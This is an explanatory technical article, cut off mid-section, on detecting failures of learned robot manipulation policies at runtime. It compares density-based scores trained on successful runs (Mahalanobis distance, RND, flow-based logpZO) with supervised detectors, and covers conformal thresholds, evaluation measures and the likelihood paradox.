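# Runtime failure detection for robot manipulation policies: density-based detectors, supervised detectors and their limits

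## What a runtime failure detector does and how it is judged

A runtime failure detector is a program that monitors a robot during a task and raises an alarm when the attempt goes wrong, so that the robot can stop, back up or call a person. The detectors described here monitor robot arms controlled by a *policy*, a learned program that turns camera images, the robot's joint and gripper readings and often a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually train such policies by imitation. People guide the arm through many successful demonstrations, and a neural network learns to reproduce them. This training doesn't teach the policy to signal that it is failing, so engineers add a separate detector.

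A *density-based detector* is trained only on successful runs and gives a high score to whatever looks unlike them. A *supervised detector* is trained on examples with labels such as success or failure. Other detectors use the policy's planned movements or estimate how far the task has advanced. The problem is the same for all of them, and researchers judge them by largely the same measures.

### The policy and the ways it fails

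In one of Robomimic's simulated manipulation tasks, an arm must pick up a square nut and place it on a peg. A *rollout* is one attempt at the task, from the start until success, failure or the time limit. At the start of the rollout, the policy receives an observation and predicts a short sequence of future actions, called an *action chunk*. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, and the policy then predicts again from a new observation. In the simulated tasks that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) used to test failure detectors, each chunk held 16 actions, and the robot executed 4 or 8 of them before the next prediction.

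Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, illustrated six ways in which a single policy failed at the nut task. The gripper never picked up the nut, the nut slipped out early or late in the rollout, or it came to rest on the peg tilted upward, downward or only slightly. These failures don't mean that the policy was bad, since one of the two they tested succeeded in 90% of 1,000 attempts.

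A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a much larger policy that engineers build on a pretrained vision-language model. It takes written instructions and handles many tasks, where the nut policy handles one. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Afford-VLA*, write the standard form as

$$p(\mathbf{a}_{t:t+H} \mid I_t, x, s_t),$$

a probability distribution over the next action chunk, given the current image $I_t$, the instruction $x$ and the robot's state $s_t$. Greater breadth does not make a VLA reliable. According to *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting VLA failures across many tasks, VLAs of that period succeeded in 80–90% of attempts at tasks from their training and in 30–60% of attempts at new ones.

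Policies trained by imitation are prone to compounding errors because the demonstrations mostly show the arm in places where a skilled operator put it. Suppose the policy closes the gripper 2 mm off-centre. The next image shows the nut slightly askew, a view that the demonstrations rarely contain, so the next prediction is slightly worse and moves the arm to a view that is rarer still. By the time the nut reaches the peg, it may sit at an angle from which no demonstration recovered. Agia counts these compounding errors among the reasons learned policies fail outside their training data. Inputs unlike that data are *out-of-distribution* (OOD), and inputs like it are *in-distribution*.

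The policy returns an action chunk for any image it receives and has no output that warns of failure. Because imitation involves no reward, the policy also never learns an explicit measure of how well it is doing. A wide spread in the predicted actions may mean that the policy is failing, or only that there are several good routes to the target object. A failing policy can also look competent. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a VLA on putting a named fruit on a plate and swapped the name in the instruction for that of another fruit on the table. In all ten attempts, the arm reached for the original fruit with purposeful movements and no sign of trouble.

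### Unfamiliar, failing now, or going to fail

An alarm can mean that the input is unfamiliar, that the rollout is failing now, or that it will fail later. In the nut task, a new tablecloth makes the input unfamiliar but may not cause a failure. A nut on the floor is a present failure, while one that sits crooked in the gripper and will jam on the peg in five seconds is a future failure.

The literature often merges these questions. Agia asks at each step whether the policy will fail if it continues for the remaining time, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) defines failure detection the same way, based on the part of the rollout seen so far. Xu and colleagues treat failure detection as a series of tests for unfamiliar input, reasoning that failed rollouts must be out-of-distribution (OOD) because the demonstrations are all successes. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe their method as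 an OOD detector, but use its highest score in a rollout to classify the rollout as a success or failure.

Results from Xu and colleagues show how much the questions can differ. They ran one policy on Toolhang, a Robomimic task in which the arm assembles a small frame, first under normal conditions and then with a camera that jumped 10 cm upward partway through. The table gives the outcomes and shows how an alarm that responded only to the camera change would have performed.

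| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar view | 77% (correctly silent) | 23% (missed failure) |
| Unfamiliar view | 53% (false alarm) | 47% (correct alarm) |

The table sorts rollouts by camera alone, whereas a real density-based detector checks every step. It can therefore catch many of the 23% that fail under the normal camera, because these rollouts often pass through unusual states, such as a dropped part, before they fail. Checking every step does not help with the 53% that succeed despite the changed view, which are cases of *benign shift*.

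It is also hard, even for people, to tell whether a robot is failing now or will fail later. For *SAFE*, annotators marked the moment in each failed rollout at which they would have taken over. Some moments were obvious, such as when an object broke. But an arm that freezes may recover or may stay stuck, and an arm that keeps missing its grasp has no single moment of failure. A few rollouts looked fine until time ran out, and for those the annotators marked the last step. Any measure that uses a failure time depends on such judgements. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses such measures because it aims to raise the alarm before the failure begins.

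### Scores and thresholds

At each step $t$, most detectors compute a *failure score* $s_t$, which should rise as things go wrong, and raise an alarm the first time the score exceeds a *threshold* $\delta_t$. The approaches differ mainly in the score. It might be the distance between the embeddings of successful runs and the current *embedding*, the vector inside the policy's network that represents the present input. Or it might be the output of a classifier. Agia adds up the scores of all steps up to the current one, so a small oddity that persists can trigger an alarm, as can a single large one.

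Scores have no natural unit, so the threshold needs some justification. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting limits with a known error rate, provides this justification using only successful rollouts. Suppose an engineer has 19 successful rollouts that she did not use to train the detector, and she will accept a false alarm on 10% of successful rollouts. She finds the highest score in each of the 19, sorts these scores and sets the threshold at the 18th smallest.

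The argument for this choice depends only on ranks. If a new successful rollout resembles the other 19, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes 19th or 20th, and the chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%. With $n$ calibration rollouts and a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest maximum, where

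$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 rollouts that the engineer might have collected. For her set, the true rate will typically differ by several percentage points (the standard deviation is about 6.5). Lower false-alarm rates need more data. A rate of 5% requires at least 19 rollouts, because with 18, even a threshold set at the largest value leaves a 1 in 19 chance of a false alarm. The rule limits only false alarms and doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any failures. Agia points out that such a guarantee would also require failed rollouts for calibration.

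A constant threshold suits a score that stays level during a successful rollout, but many scores do not. They may rise whenever the gripper touches something, or grow with time. Xu and colleagues therefore use functional conformal prediction, which yields a *conformal band*, a threshold that varies over the rollout. The method has four steps.

1. Split the successful calibration rollouts into two groups, A and B.
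2. From group A, compute the mean score $\mu_t$ at each step and a width $w_t$. In the main version, $w_t$ is the largest deviation from the mean at that step, after the removal of the most extreme rollouts. A simpler version uses the same width throughout.
3. For each rollout $j$ in group B, find its greatest excess over the mean, $D_j = \max_t \,(s_t^j - \mu_t)/w_t$.
4. Take $h$, the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of the values $D_j$, and set the threshold to $\delta_t = \mu_t + h\,w_t$.

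(Xu and colleagues write the difference in step 3 as the mean minus the score, but an upper limit requires the score minus the mean.) Step 3 reduces a whole rollout to one number, so the argument from ranks applies again, and the permitted rate covers the entire rollout rather than each time step separately. Suppose that $h$ is 1.8. While the arm carries the nut, the scores of successful runs have a mean of 2.0 and a width of 0.5, so the threshold is 2.9. During insertion the scores vary more, with a mean of 3.0 and a width of 1.5, so the threshold is 5.7. A score of 4 therefore raises an alarm while the arm carries the nut but not during insertion.

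For the nut task, Xu and colleagues calibrated one policy's band on 269 successful rollouts for the mean and 629 for the width. On physical robots, they used only 12 to 23 rollouts for the width. The permitted rate there was 5%, which requires at least 19 rollouts, and five of the eight calibrations had fewer.

Both kinds of threshold depend on the assumption of exchangeability, which means that if a new successful rollout were shuffled in among the calibration rollouts, no one could tell from the scores which one was new. A new task or a changed scene can break this assumption. Xu and colleagues found that on a physical robot, thresholds from familiar scenes sometimes flagged nearly every successful rollout as a failure after the scene changed.

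### Measures, with a worked example

Suppose 100 rollouts contain 80 successes and 20 failures, and a detector flags 15 of the failures and 8 of the successes. Its *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of failed rollouts that it flags, is 15/20. Its *true negative rate* (TNR), the share of successful rollouts that it does not flag, is 72/80. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of TPR and TNR. The table compares this detector with two useless ones.

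| Detector | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 15 failures and 8 successes | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.825 | 0.87 |
| Always fires | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Never fires | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Plain accuracy, the share of all rollouts that the detector classifies correctly, is misleadingly high for a detector that never fires, because most rollouts succeed. Balanced accuracy is 0.5, or chance level, for both a detector that never fires and one that always fires. The camera alarm in the Toolhang table would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.63 over equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar rollouts.

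Detectors that always fire also occur in practice. Agia tested detectors on a task in which two robots close a box, using boxes with proportions outside the training range. The policy still succeeded in 41% of attempts, but three detectors that measured how far the embeddings lay from those of earlier successes flagged every rollout, for a TPR of 1.00 and a TNR of 0.00.

Xu and colleagues also report a weighted accuracy, $\beta \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\beta) \cdot \mathrm{TNR}$, where $\beta$ is the share of rollouts that succeed. When most rollouts succeed, this measure puts most of its weight on catching failures and little on avoiding false alarms, so it can rank a detector that always fires above a useful one. In the example above, $\beta$ is 0.8, so the detector that always fires scores 0.80 and the useful detector scores 0.78.

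An operator cannot tell from these figures how often an alarm will be right, because that depends on how common failures are. In the example, 15 of the 23 alarms are correct. If the same detector were used on a policy that succeeds 98% of the time, 1,000 rollouts would produce 15 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 13% of alarms would be correct.

*Detection time* measures how soon the alarm comes. *SAFE* expresses it as a fraction of the rollout and averages it over the failed rollouts, counting a missed failure as 1. Xu and colleagues count time steps from the start of the rollout and compare the count with the length of a successful rollout, about 151 steps for the nut task. An alarm much later than that is of little use. A detector that fires at the first step of every rollout has the best possible detection time, so detection time means little without the TNR.

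The most common summary is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Researchers usually compute it from the highest score in each rollout. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing scores. It is a risky guide to deployment because it depends only on the order of the scores, while an alarm depends on whether a score crosses a fixed threshold. Suppose successes in the calibration set peak between 1 and 3, and the engineer sets the threshold at 3. In a new kitchen every score rises, so that successes peak between 5 and 7 and failures between 8 and 10. Every failure still scores above every success, so AUROC is 1.0, but with the old threshold the detector fires on every rollout and balanced accuracy is 0.5.

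AUROC also depends on the unit being scored. The monitor in *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.909 for whole episodes and 0.788 for individual states, over the same 600 rollouts. The choice of unit can even reverse a comparison between detectors. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared their progress-based detector with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the average of the training data relative to the spread of that data. On tasks that the detectors had seen in training, the Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC (0.986 against 0.796) when each new prediction by the policy was scored, but the lower one (0.775 against 0.910) when each rollout received a single score. A detector can be excellent at spotting a disturbed image and mediocre at picking out bad rollouts, so its AUROC for one should not be used as evidence of how well it does the other.

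### Why the length of an attempt matters

The LIBERO simulator, a common test bed for VLAs, ends a rollout when the robot finishes the task or time runs out, so failed rollouts always last the maximum time and successful ones are shorter. *SAFE* notes in its appendix that even a detector whose score is just the number of steps so far, $s_t = t$, would separate successes from failures perfectly, without using any information about the robot's behavior.

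Rollout length can also affect the scores of real detectors in less obvious ways. A score that accumulates over time grows larger in longer rollouts, and a score that compares progress with elapsed time depends on time directly. Even a score of pure noise tends to be higher for longer rollouts if the evaluation uses its maximum, because more steps give more chances of a high value. If each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a stray peak, a rollout of 150 steps has a 14% chance of at least one, and a rollout of 400 steps has a 33% chance.

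For its AUROC comparison on LIBERO, *SAFE* finds the shortest rollout for each task and cuts every other rollout of that task to the same length. This makes the comparison fair but ignores any sign of failure that appears after the cut. In its experiments on physical robots, *SAFE* instead lets every rollout run for the same fixed time, whether or not the robot has succeeded. If an evaluation does neither, a high AUROC may partly reflect failed rollouts running longer than successful ones.

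### Test beds

Most of the evidence on failure detectors comes from five simulated test beds.

- Robomimic offers single-purpose tasks of varying difficulty, from moving a drink can between bins to passing a hammer between two arms.
- LIBERO sets household tasks with written instructions, and researchers often use its hardest suite, LIBERO-10, which has ten long tasks.
- LIBERO-Plus repeats LIBERO under seven kinds of *perturbation*, or controlled change: camera position, lighting, background, object layout, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction and sensor noise.
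- SimplerEnv reproduces in simulation the scenes of well-known datasets from physical robots, and covers two different robots.
- VLABench has ten tasks, such as picking out a named fruit or playing card, with 500 demonstrations of each.

Wang and colleagues' policy succeeded in 97.4% of attempts on LIBERO, 78.1% on LIBERO-Plus and 58.1% on SimplerEnv. Such a policy rarely fails on ordinary LIBERO, which leaves few failures for testing a detector. LIBERO-Plus provides many failures, as well as many perturbed rollouts that succeed.

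## The case for learning only from successful runs

If a policy succeeds in 97.4% of its attempts, an engineer would have to run it more than 3,800 times to collect 100 failed rollouts for training a detector. On a physical robot, someone would also have to reset the scene and label the outcome after each attempt. Collecting successful examples takes almost no extra work, because the engineer already has the demonstrations that trained the policy.

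Xu and colleagues built their detection framework, FAIL-Detect, on this difference. It fits a model to successful runs and compares the resulting failure score with a conformal band.

### Why leave failures out

The main argument is that nobody can list every failure in advance. A single policy failed at the nut task in six different ways, and there are more ways to fail at a task with more objects or stages. A classifier trained on five of these has no example of the sixth, and Xu and colleagues warn that such classifiers may not generalize to failures they were not trained on. Agia likewise distinguishes monitors for failure modes known beforehand from monitors for unknown failures, and aims to detect the unknown ones. A model of success doesn't require a list of failures. If it describes successful runs well, any departure from them raises the score, even one that nobody anticipated.

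Learning only from successful runs also avoids the work and risk of collecting failures. Xu and colleagues point to an earlier project in which a robot gathered its own failures by resetting the scene after each attempt. It needed about 2,000 trajectories, or roughly two hours of robot time, which they consider hard to scale. Two hours is not much for a single task, but an engineer must repeat the process for every new one, and a person has to reset many scenes, such as a table covered in spilled liquid. Some failures also break things or endanger people, so nobody wants to produce them on purpose.

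The argument depends on failed runs looking different from successful ones early enough to intervene. It does not require every unusual run to fail, though harmless differences can cause false alarms. Xu and colleagues therefore want a score that clearly separates successes from failures and is fast enough to compute while the robot moves.

### Distances from successful data

The simplest scores measure how far a new observation lies from those from successful runs. Let $o$ be the observation as a vector of $d$ numbers. In FAIL-Detect, $o$ combines image embeddings from the policy's visual encoder with the robot's state, over the two most recent time steps. The dimension $d$ is 274 for the nut task and 6,732 for a task in which two physical arms clean up a spill.

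The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the mean $\mu$ of the successful observations and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together:

$$s_{\text{Mah}}(o) = \sqrt{(o-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (o-\mu)}.$$

Suppose an observation has only two numbers, the gripper's opening and the hand's height, which vary independently. While the arm carries the nut successfully, the opening averages 20 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the height averages 200 mm with a standard deviation of 50 mm. An opening of 15 mm is therefore 5 standard deviations from its average, while a height of 250 mm is only 1. Ordinary distance would reverse the ranking, at 5 mm and 50 mm, so a detector using it would miss a gripper that had closed too far.

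One mean and one covariance matrix describe a single cloud of data. If half the demonstrations approach the peg from the left and half from the right, the mean lies between the two routes, where no successful run ever went. An arm in that gap gets a low score. *Nearest-neighbour distance* avoids this by storing the successful observations and measuring the distance to the $k$-th closest:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(o) = \lVert o - o_{(k)} \rVert.$$

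Setting $k$ above 1 keeps one stray demonstration from making a strange region look normal. The method needs no training, but it must store the data and search them at every step, and it depends on each feature being scaled sensibly.

*PCA with k-means* replaces the stored observations with a few representative points. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which successful observations vary most, and the detector keeps only those directions. The k-means algorithm then divides the projected data into clusters, each with a centre $c_j$. Xu and colleagues used 64 clusters, so with the kept directions as the columns of a matrix $W$, the score is

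$$s_{\text{PCA}}(o) = \min_{1 \le j \le 64} \lVert W^\top (o-\mu) - c_j \rVert.$$

This takes little compute, but the projection can remove the evidence of a failure. In the two-number example, a detector that kept one direction would keep the hand's height, because it varies more, and discard the gripper's opening. It would then give the same score whether the gripper held the nut or had dropped it.

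### Scores from a network's errors

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an observation into a distribution $q(z \mid o)$ over a short code $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the observation from a code drawn from that distribution. Engineers train the two on successful data to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid o)}\big[-\log p(o \mid z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid o)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

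The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second keeps the codes close to standard Gaussian noise, so that they cannot store each training example separately. The usual failure score at runtime is the reconstruction error, $\lVert o - \hat{o} \rVert^2$, where $\hat{o}$ is the rebuilt observation. The score works if the networks can rebuild only what resembles their training data. But a decoder that rebuilds edges and textures well in general may rebuild a dropped nut as accurately as a held one.

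*Random network distillation* (RND) also measures a network's error, but on an arbitrary problem. An engineer creates a target network $f_T$ with random weights and never trains it. She then trains a second network, the predictor $f_\theta$, to reproduce the target's outputs on successful data. The failure score is the remaining difference:

$$s_{\text{RND}}(A_t, O_t) = \lVert f_T(A_t, O_t) - f_\theta(A_t, O_t) \rVert^2.$$

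Here $O_t$ is the observation and $A_t$ is the action chunk that the policy has predicted. The target's outputs follow no rule that the predictor could use to generalize, so the predictor should match them only near its training data. FAIL-Detect's version takes both the observation and the actions as input, so it can flag unusual actions in a familiar scene.

How well RND works depends on the choice of networks. A predictor that generalizes too well gives low scores everywhere, and one that is too small gives high scores even on successful runs. In simulation, Xu and colleagues used a network a quarter of the policy's size and trained it for 200 passes through the data. On physical robots, they used one as large as the policy to improve performance and trained it for 2,000 passes.

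### From observations to noise

A *normalizing flow* is a reversible transformation between data and standard Gaussian noise. In a *continuous normalizing flow*, a neural network $f_\theta$ gives a velocity at every point, and following these velocities turns an observation into noise. FAIL-Detect trains the network by *flow matching*.

1. Take a successful observation $o$, a random noise vector $z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$ and a random time $s$ between 0 and 1.
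2. Find the point $x_s = (1-s)\,o + s\,z$ on the straight line between them.
3. Train the network so that $f_\theta(x_s, s)$ comes as close as possible to $z - o$, the direction from the observation to the noise.

Many such lines cross at each point, so the network learns their average direction. To transform a new observation, a program starts at $x_0 = o$ and follows $dx_s/ds = f_\theta(x_s, s)$ until $s = 1$, where it reaches the observation's noise vector, $z_o$. If the flow fits well, the noise vectors of successful observations look like ordinary Gaussian noise.

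The flow also gives the likelihood of the observation itself:

$$\log p(o) = \log \mathcal{N}(z_o; 0, I) + \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot f_\theta(x_s, s)\, ds.$$

The first term measures how plausible the noise vector is. The second integrates the divergence, the rate at which the flow stretches or compresses the space around the observation. Suppose one component of the observation has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 across successful runs. The flow must stretch it tenfold to produce standard noise, so an observed value of 0.3 becomes a noise value of 3. The integral contributes $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, to correct the density for this stretching.

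With hundreds of dimensions, this integral is hard to compute. An exact value requires one derivative for each dimension at every step along the path, or 274 derivatives per step for the nut task and 6,732 for the spill. Random estimates are cheaper but noisy. Xu and colleagues tested the full likelihood as a score, which they call lopO, and proposed a second score that leaves the integral out. Since the density of Gaussian noise depends only on the vector's length,

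$$\log p(z_o) = C - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z_o \rVert^2,$$

they use the squared length as the failure score:

$$s_{\text{logpZO}}(o) = \lVert z_o \rVert^2.$$

In the one-number example, the observation of 0.3 scores 9, which is the square of its Mahalanobis distance. The score equals the squared distance in any number of dimensions if successful data are Gaussian and the flow is exact. In that sense, logpZO extends the Mahalanobis distance to data with a more complicated shape, such as the two routes to the peg.

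The idea had precedents outside robotics. According to *Flownomaly* (2026), a paper on finding defects in images, earlier detectors such as CFLOW-AD and FastFlow computed their scores from a flow's likelihood or from the probability of its noise vector.

Xu and colleagues describe how to compute logpZO in two different ways. Their main text follows the flow from 0 to 1, as above. Their appendix takes a single step, $z_o = o + f_\theta(o, 0)$, and describes the result as close to a sample of Gaussian noise. With an ideal network, however, the single step would end at zero for every observation. At $s = 0$ the input contains no noise, so the best prediction of $z$ is its average, which is zero, and the ideal velocity is $-o$. Any score above zero reflects the network's error, which should grow on unfamiliar inputs. The one-step version thus works more like a VAE's reconstruction error or RND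 than like a likelihood.

### How well FAIL-Detect performed

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores. They call the first six in the table *learned*, because each requires its own trained network, and the other three *post-hoc*.

| Score | Input | What a high value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observation | A long noise vector |
| lopO | Observation | A low likelihood for the observation itself |
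| RND | Observation and actions | A large error in predicting the random network |
| CFM | Observation | A curved path from observation to noise |
| NatPN | Observation | Uncertainty about which cluster of successful data the observation belongs to |
| DER | Observation and actions | Uncertainty about which actions suit the observation |
| PCA with k-means | Observation | A large distance from all 64 cluster centres |
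| SPARC | Actions | Jerky planned movement |
| STAC | Actions | Disagreement between successive plans |

The simulated tests used four Robomimic tasks: the nut task, Toolhang, moving a drink can and passing a hammer between two arms. The researchers ran a flow-matching policy on each task 1,000 times under normal conditions and 2,000 times with a camera that moved partway through. They also tested a second type of policy on fewer rollouts. The physical tests gave a two-armed robot two tasks. In one, it had to fold a red towel twice and push it to a corner of the table. In the other, one arm had to right a fallen cup while the second wiped up the spill with a towel and put the towel back. These tests used 20 or 50 rollouts per condition. The altered conditions included a crumpled towel, a towel of a new colour and a person who pulled the towel away after the first fold.

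Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot when the best-performing score in each setting was chosen after the results were known. An engineer who must choose one score beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

In the main simulated comparison, the researchers ranked nine scores in 16 cases: four tasks, with and without the camera change, each judged by two measures of accuracy. logpZO ranked in the top three in 11 cases, RND in 10, STAC in nine and PCA with k-means in three. A score with no advantage over the others would reach the top three in about five. The results support learned scores over simple clustering, and because logpZO ranked higher overall than lopO, they also support leaving out the divergence integral.

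logpZO's lead over RND is less secure. The 16 cases come from only eight sets of rollouts, each scored once by balanced accuracy and once by weighted accuracy. Xu and colleagues report that logpZO did especially well on weighted accuracy, while RND was better at combining a high true positive rate with a high true negative rate. Weighted accuracy often gives little weight to false alarms, so doing well on it is a poor reason to prefer logpZO.

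On the physical robot, logpZO ranked in the top three in 9 of 12 cases, RND in 8 and PCA with k-means in 7. The samples were small. In one test, the policy failed in 12 of 50 rollouts after the towel changed colour, so catching or missing a single failure changes the true positive rate by about eight percentage points.

Speed is a clearer advantage. On one graphics processor, logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step on the nut task. STAC, which samples 256 action chunks at each step to check whether the policy's plans agree, took 1.45 seconds, so the researchers left it out of the physical tests. logpZO was also among the three fastest methods to raise an alarm in seven of the eight simulated settings. In the researchers' illustrated examples, the alarms coincide with visible events, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper or a robot failing to complete a fold.

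Later comparisons are less favourable to logpZO. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) compared the Mahalanobis distance, RND and logpZO, all computed from the last-layer features of VLAs on physical tasks. RND performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on most tasks, while logpZO's results varied from task to task. Preparing the detector took 70 minutes with the Mahalanobis distance, 153 with RND and 183 with logpZO, and *VLA-FAIL* recommends the Mahalanobis distance as the default. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) compared a normalizing flow with a model that predicts how objects will move. The flow separated success from failure less reliably, and its quality varied greatly between training runs.

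Neither comparison is conclusive, because both papers propose competing detectors and *VLA-FAIL* trained RND and logpZO only once for most tasks. Still, the results weaken the case for logpZO as a general default. If the features of a large policy are already close to Gaussian, a flow can add little to the Mahalanobis distance, and training it introduces another source of error.

### When unfamiliar data look likely

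A generative model can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to its training data. Researchers discovered this problem earlier with ordinary images, and it also affects density-based detectors.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.39, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. On average, Glow gave a house number a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a photograph of the kind it was trained on. VAEs and PixelCNN, another type of generative model, also gave house numbers higher likelihoods. When Glow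 was trained on house numbers instead, it gave them higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the effect to what flows learn from pixels. The flows they studied transform one part of an image using the rest, and an image gets a high likelihood when the network can predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones. Because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any picture, a flow trained only on pictures of clothing could also predict the hidden pixels of handwritten digits, and it gave the digits a higher likelihood than the clothing. Detection improved when the researchers trained flows on high-level features describing an image's content.

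This is partly reassuring for robots because FAIL-Detect applies its flow to embeddings rather than raw pixels, but a policy's embeddings may still retain much of an image's appearance.

The work on Glow also bears on the choice between lopO and logpZO. Nalisnick and colleagues split the likelihood into its two terms. The noise term mostly worked as intended and was slightly lower for house numbers. The volume term, which corresponds to the divergence integral, was so much higher for house numbers that it reversed the order of the likelihoods. A score that drops the volume term, as logpZO does, would have avoided the reversal in that experiment.

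The researchers then trained a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image, so only the noise term could affect the ranking. House numbers still received the higher likelihood, so dropping the volume term does not fully solve the problem. With a Gaussian noise distribution, this higher likelihood means that the house numbers' noise vectors were shorter than those of the CIFAR-10 images.

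### Why a short noise vector can be abnormal

In high dimensions, standard Gaussian samples usually lie far from the centre of the distribution, even though the density is highest there. A sample's squared length is the sum of $d$ squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. In 100 dimensions, a normal input scores about 100, give or take 14. These figures hold if the program follows the full flow and the flow fits the successful data.

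An input that scores 20 is more than five standard deviations below the average, and fewer than one normal input in $10^{17}$ would score so low. FAIL-Detect raises an alarm only when the score is too high, so it would treat this input as exceptionally familiar. The squared Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness in high dimensions. An observation exactly at the mean scores 0, even though successful observations almost never lie there.

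Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test that rejects likelihoods on both sides of the normal range. Applied to logpZO, the idea would be to raise an alarm when

$$\big|\,\lVert z_o \rVert^2 - d\,\big| > \epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon$ set from successful rollouts. The paper credits Choi and colleagues with an earlier method of this kind, which transforms data into Gaussian noise and rejects points on either side of the normal range of lengths. Adding a lower limit to a conformal band would require little computation. At a fixed rate of false alarms, however, the detector would have to share the permitted errors between the two limits, and might catch fewer of the failures that score too high.

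A vector can also have the right length and still be abnormal. For example, a list of 100 ones has a squared length of exactly 100 but is clearly not random noise. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) therefore test whether the entries of the noise vector look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They use one statistic to compare the distribution of the entries with the standard normal and another to look for regular patterns among them.

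They trained flow-matching models, the type logpZO uses, on images. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.105 for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, so the reversal persists in this newer type of model. A two-sided likelihood test reached 0.790 and their own method 0.946. With photographs of celebrities in place of house numbers, the two-sided test fell to 0.421, below chance, because those images had likelihoods similar to CIFAR-10's. Their own method reached only 0.671.

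Researchers disagree about the cause of the likelihood paradox. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue that when data lie close to a thin surface in a high-dimensional space, a region can have very high density but hold almost no probability because its volume is so small. They combine the likelihood with an estimate of the local number of dimensions. Others blame errors in the fitted model. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, leaves the flow unchanged and adds stronger disturbances to inputs that look less like stored normal examples, which lowers their likelihood.

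All these experiments used images, not robot rollouts, so they do not measure how often a failing robot would produce an abnormally low score. Covering the camera lens would be a sensible test, because Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) note that an all-black image had the highest density of any input they tested on a model of clothing pictures. If the policy's encoder and the flow place a black frame near the centre of the noise distribution, logpZO would not raise an alarm when the robot lost its view.

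### Robot state, images and what to model

A detector can perform well while making little use of the images. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes followed the visual features less closely than simple information about the robot's state, such as whether the gripper was open or closed.

The gripper reading alone is enough to detect some failures. When a nut slips out, for example, the fingers may close further than they ever do in a successful run. But a nut held at the wrong angle can leave the gripper opening unchanged, so only the images would show the problem. Reliance on the gripper reading also complicates claims about detecting unknown failures. A detector may catch many kinds of failure in one set of tasks because they all disturb the gripper, and then miss a kind that does not. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for score networks that make fuller use of visual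 information. They also note that their scores use only recent observations and could draw on a longer history.

Newer detectors still learn only from successful runs but change what they model. *RAFAIL* (2026) scores the relationships between objects, such as a gripper and a cup, separately from the rest of the scene. Before deployment, a vision-language model labels the successful demonstrations with task progress and the importance of each relationship. At runtime, a smaller model estimates that importance and gives less weight to relationships that do not matter at that moment. The separate scores also indicate which relationship has gone wrong, which a single distance over the whole observation cannot do.

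*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) presents a detector that uses recent images and the robot's intended actions to model how the scene should look a short time later. It gives a high score when the actual outcome does not fit. A gripper that closes as planned but leaves the object behind can therefore score high, even if each image looks ordinary on its own. The researchers trained the model on successful demonstrations and set its thresholds from a small number of successful rollouts. In four surgery-inspired tasks with twenty kinds of failure, the detector caught more failures through the wrist camera than the comparison methods did, and its false-alarm rate stayed low.

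## The case for learning from labelled failures

Users of a VLA can ask for tasks that nobody demonstrated. A household robot might have to put away a new kind of mug or fold an unfamiliar shirt. Either rollout would look unlike the earlier successes, whether or not the robot completed the task. *SAFE* therefore calls it overly restrictive to count every unseen scenario as a failure, and trains its detector on both failed and successful rollouts.

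Examples of both successes and failures let a classifier learn which differences predict failure. If mugs of many shapes appear in both, it can learn to ignore a mug's shape and to treat a gripper closed on nothing as a sign of failure. Xu and colleagues warn that the classifier may miss failures at a new task if they have nothing in common with failures at the tasks it was trained on.

### Outcome labels and input labels

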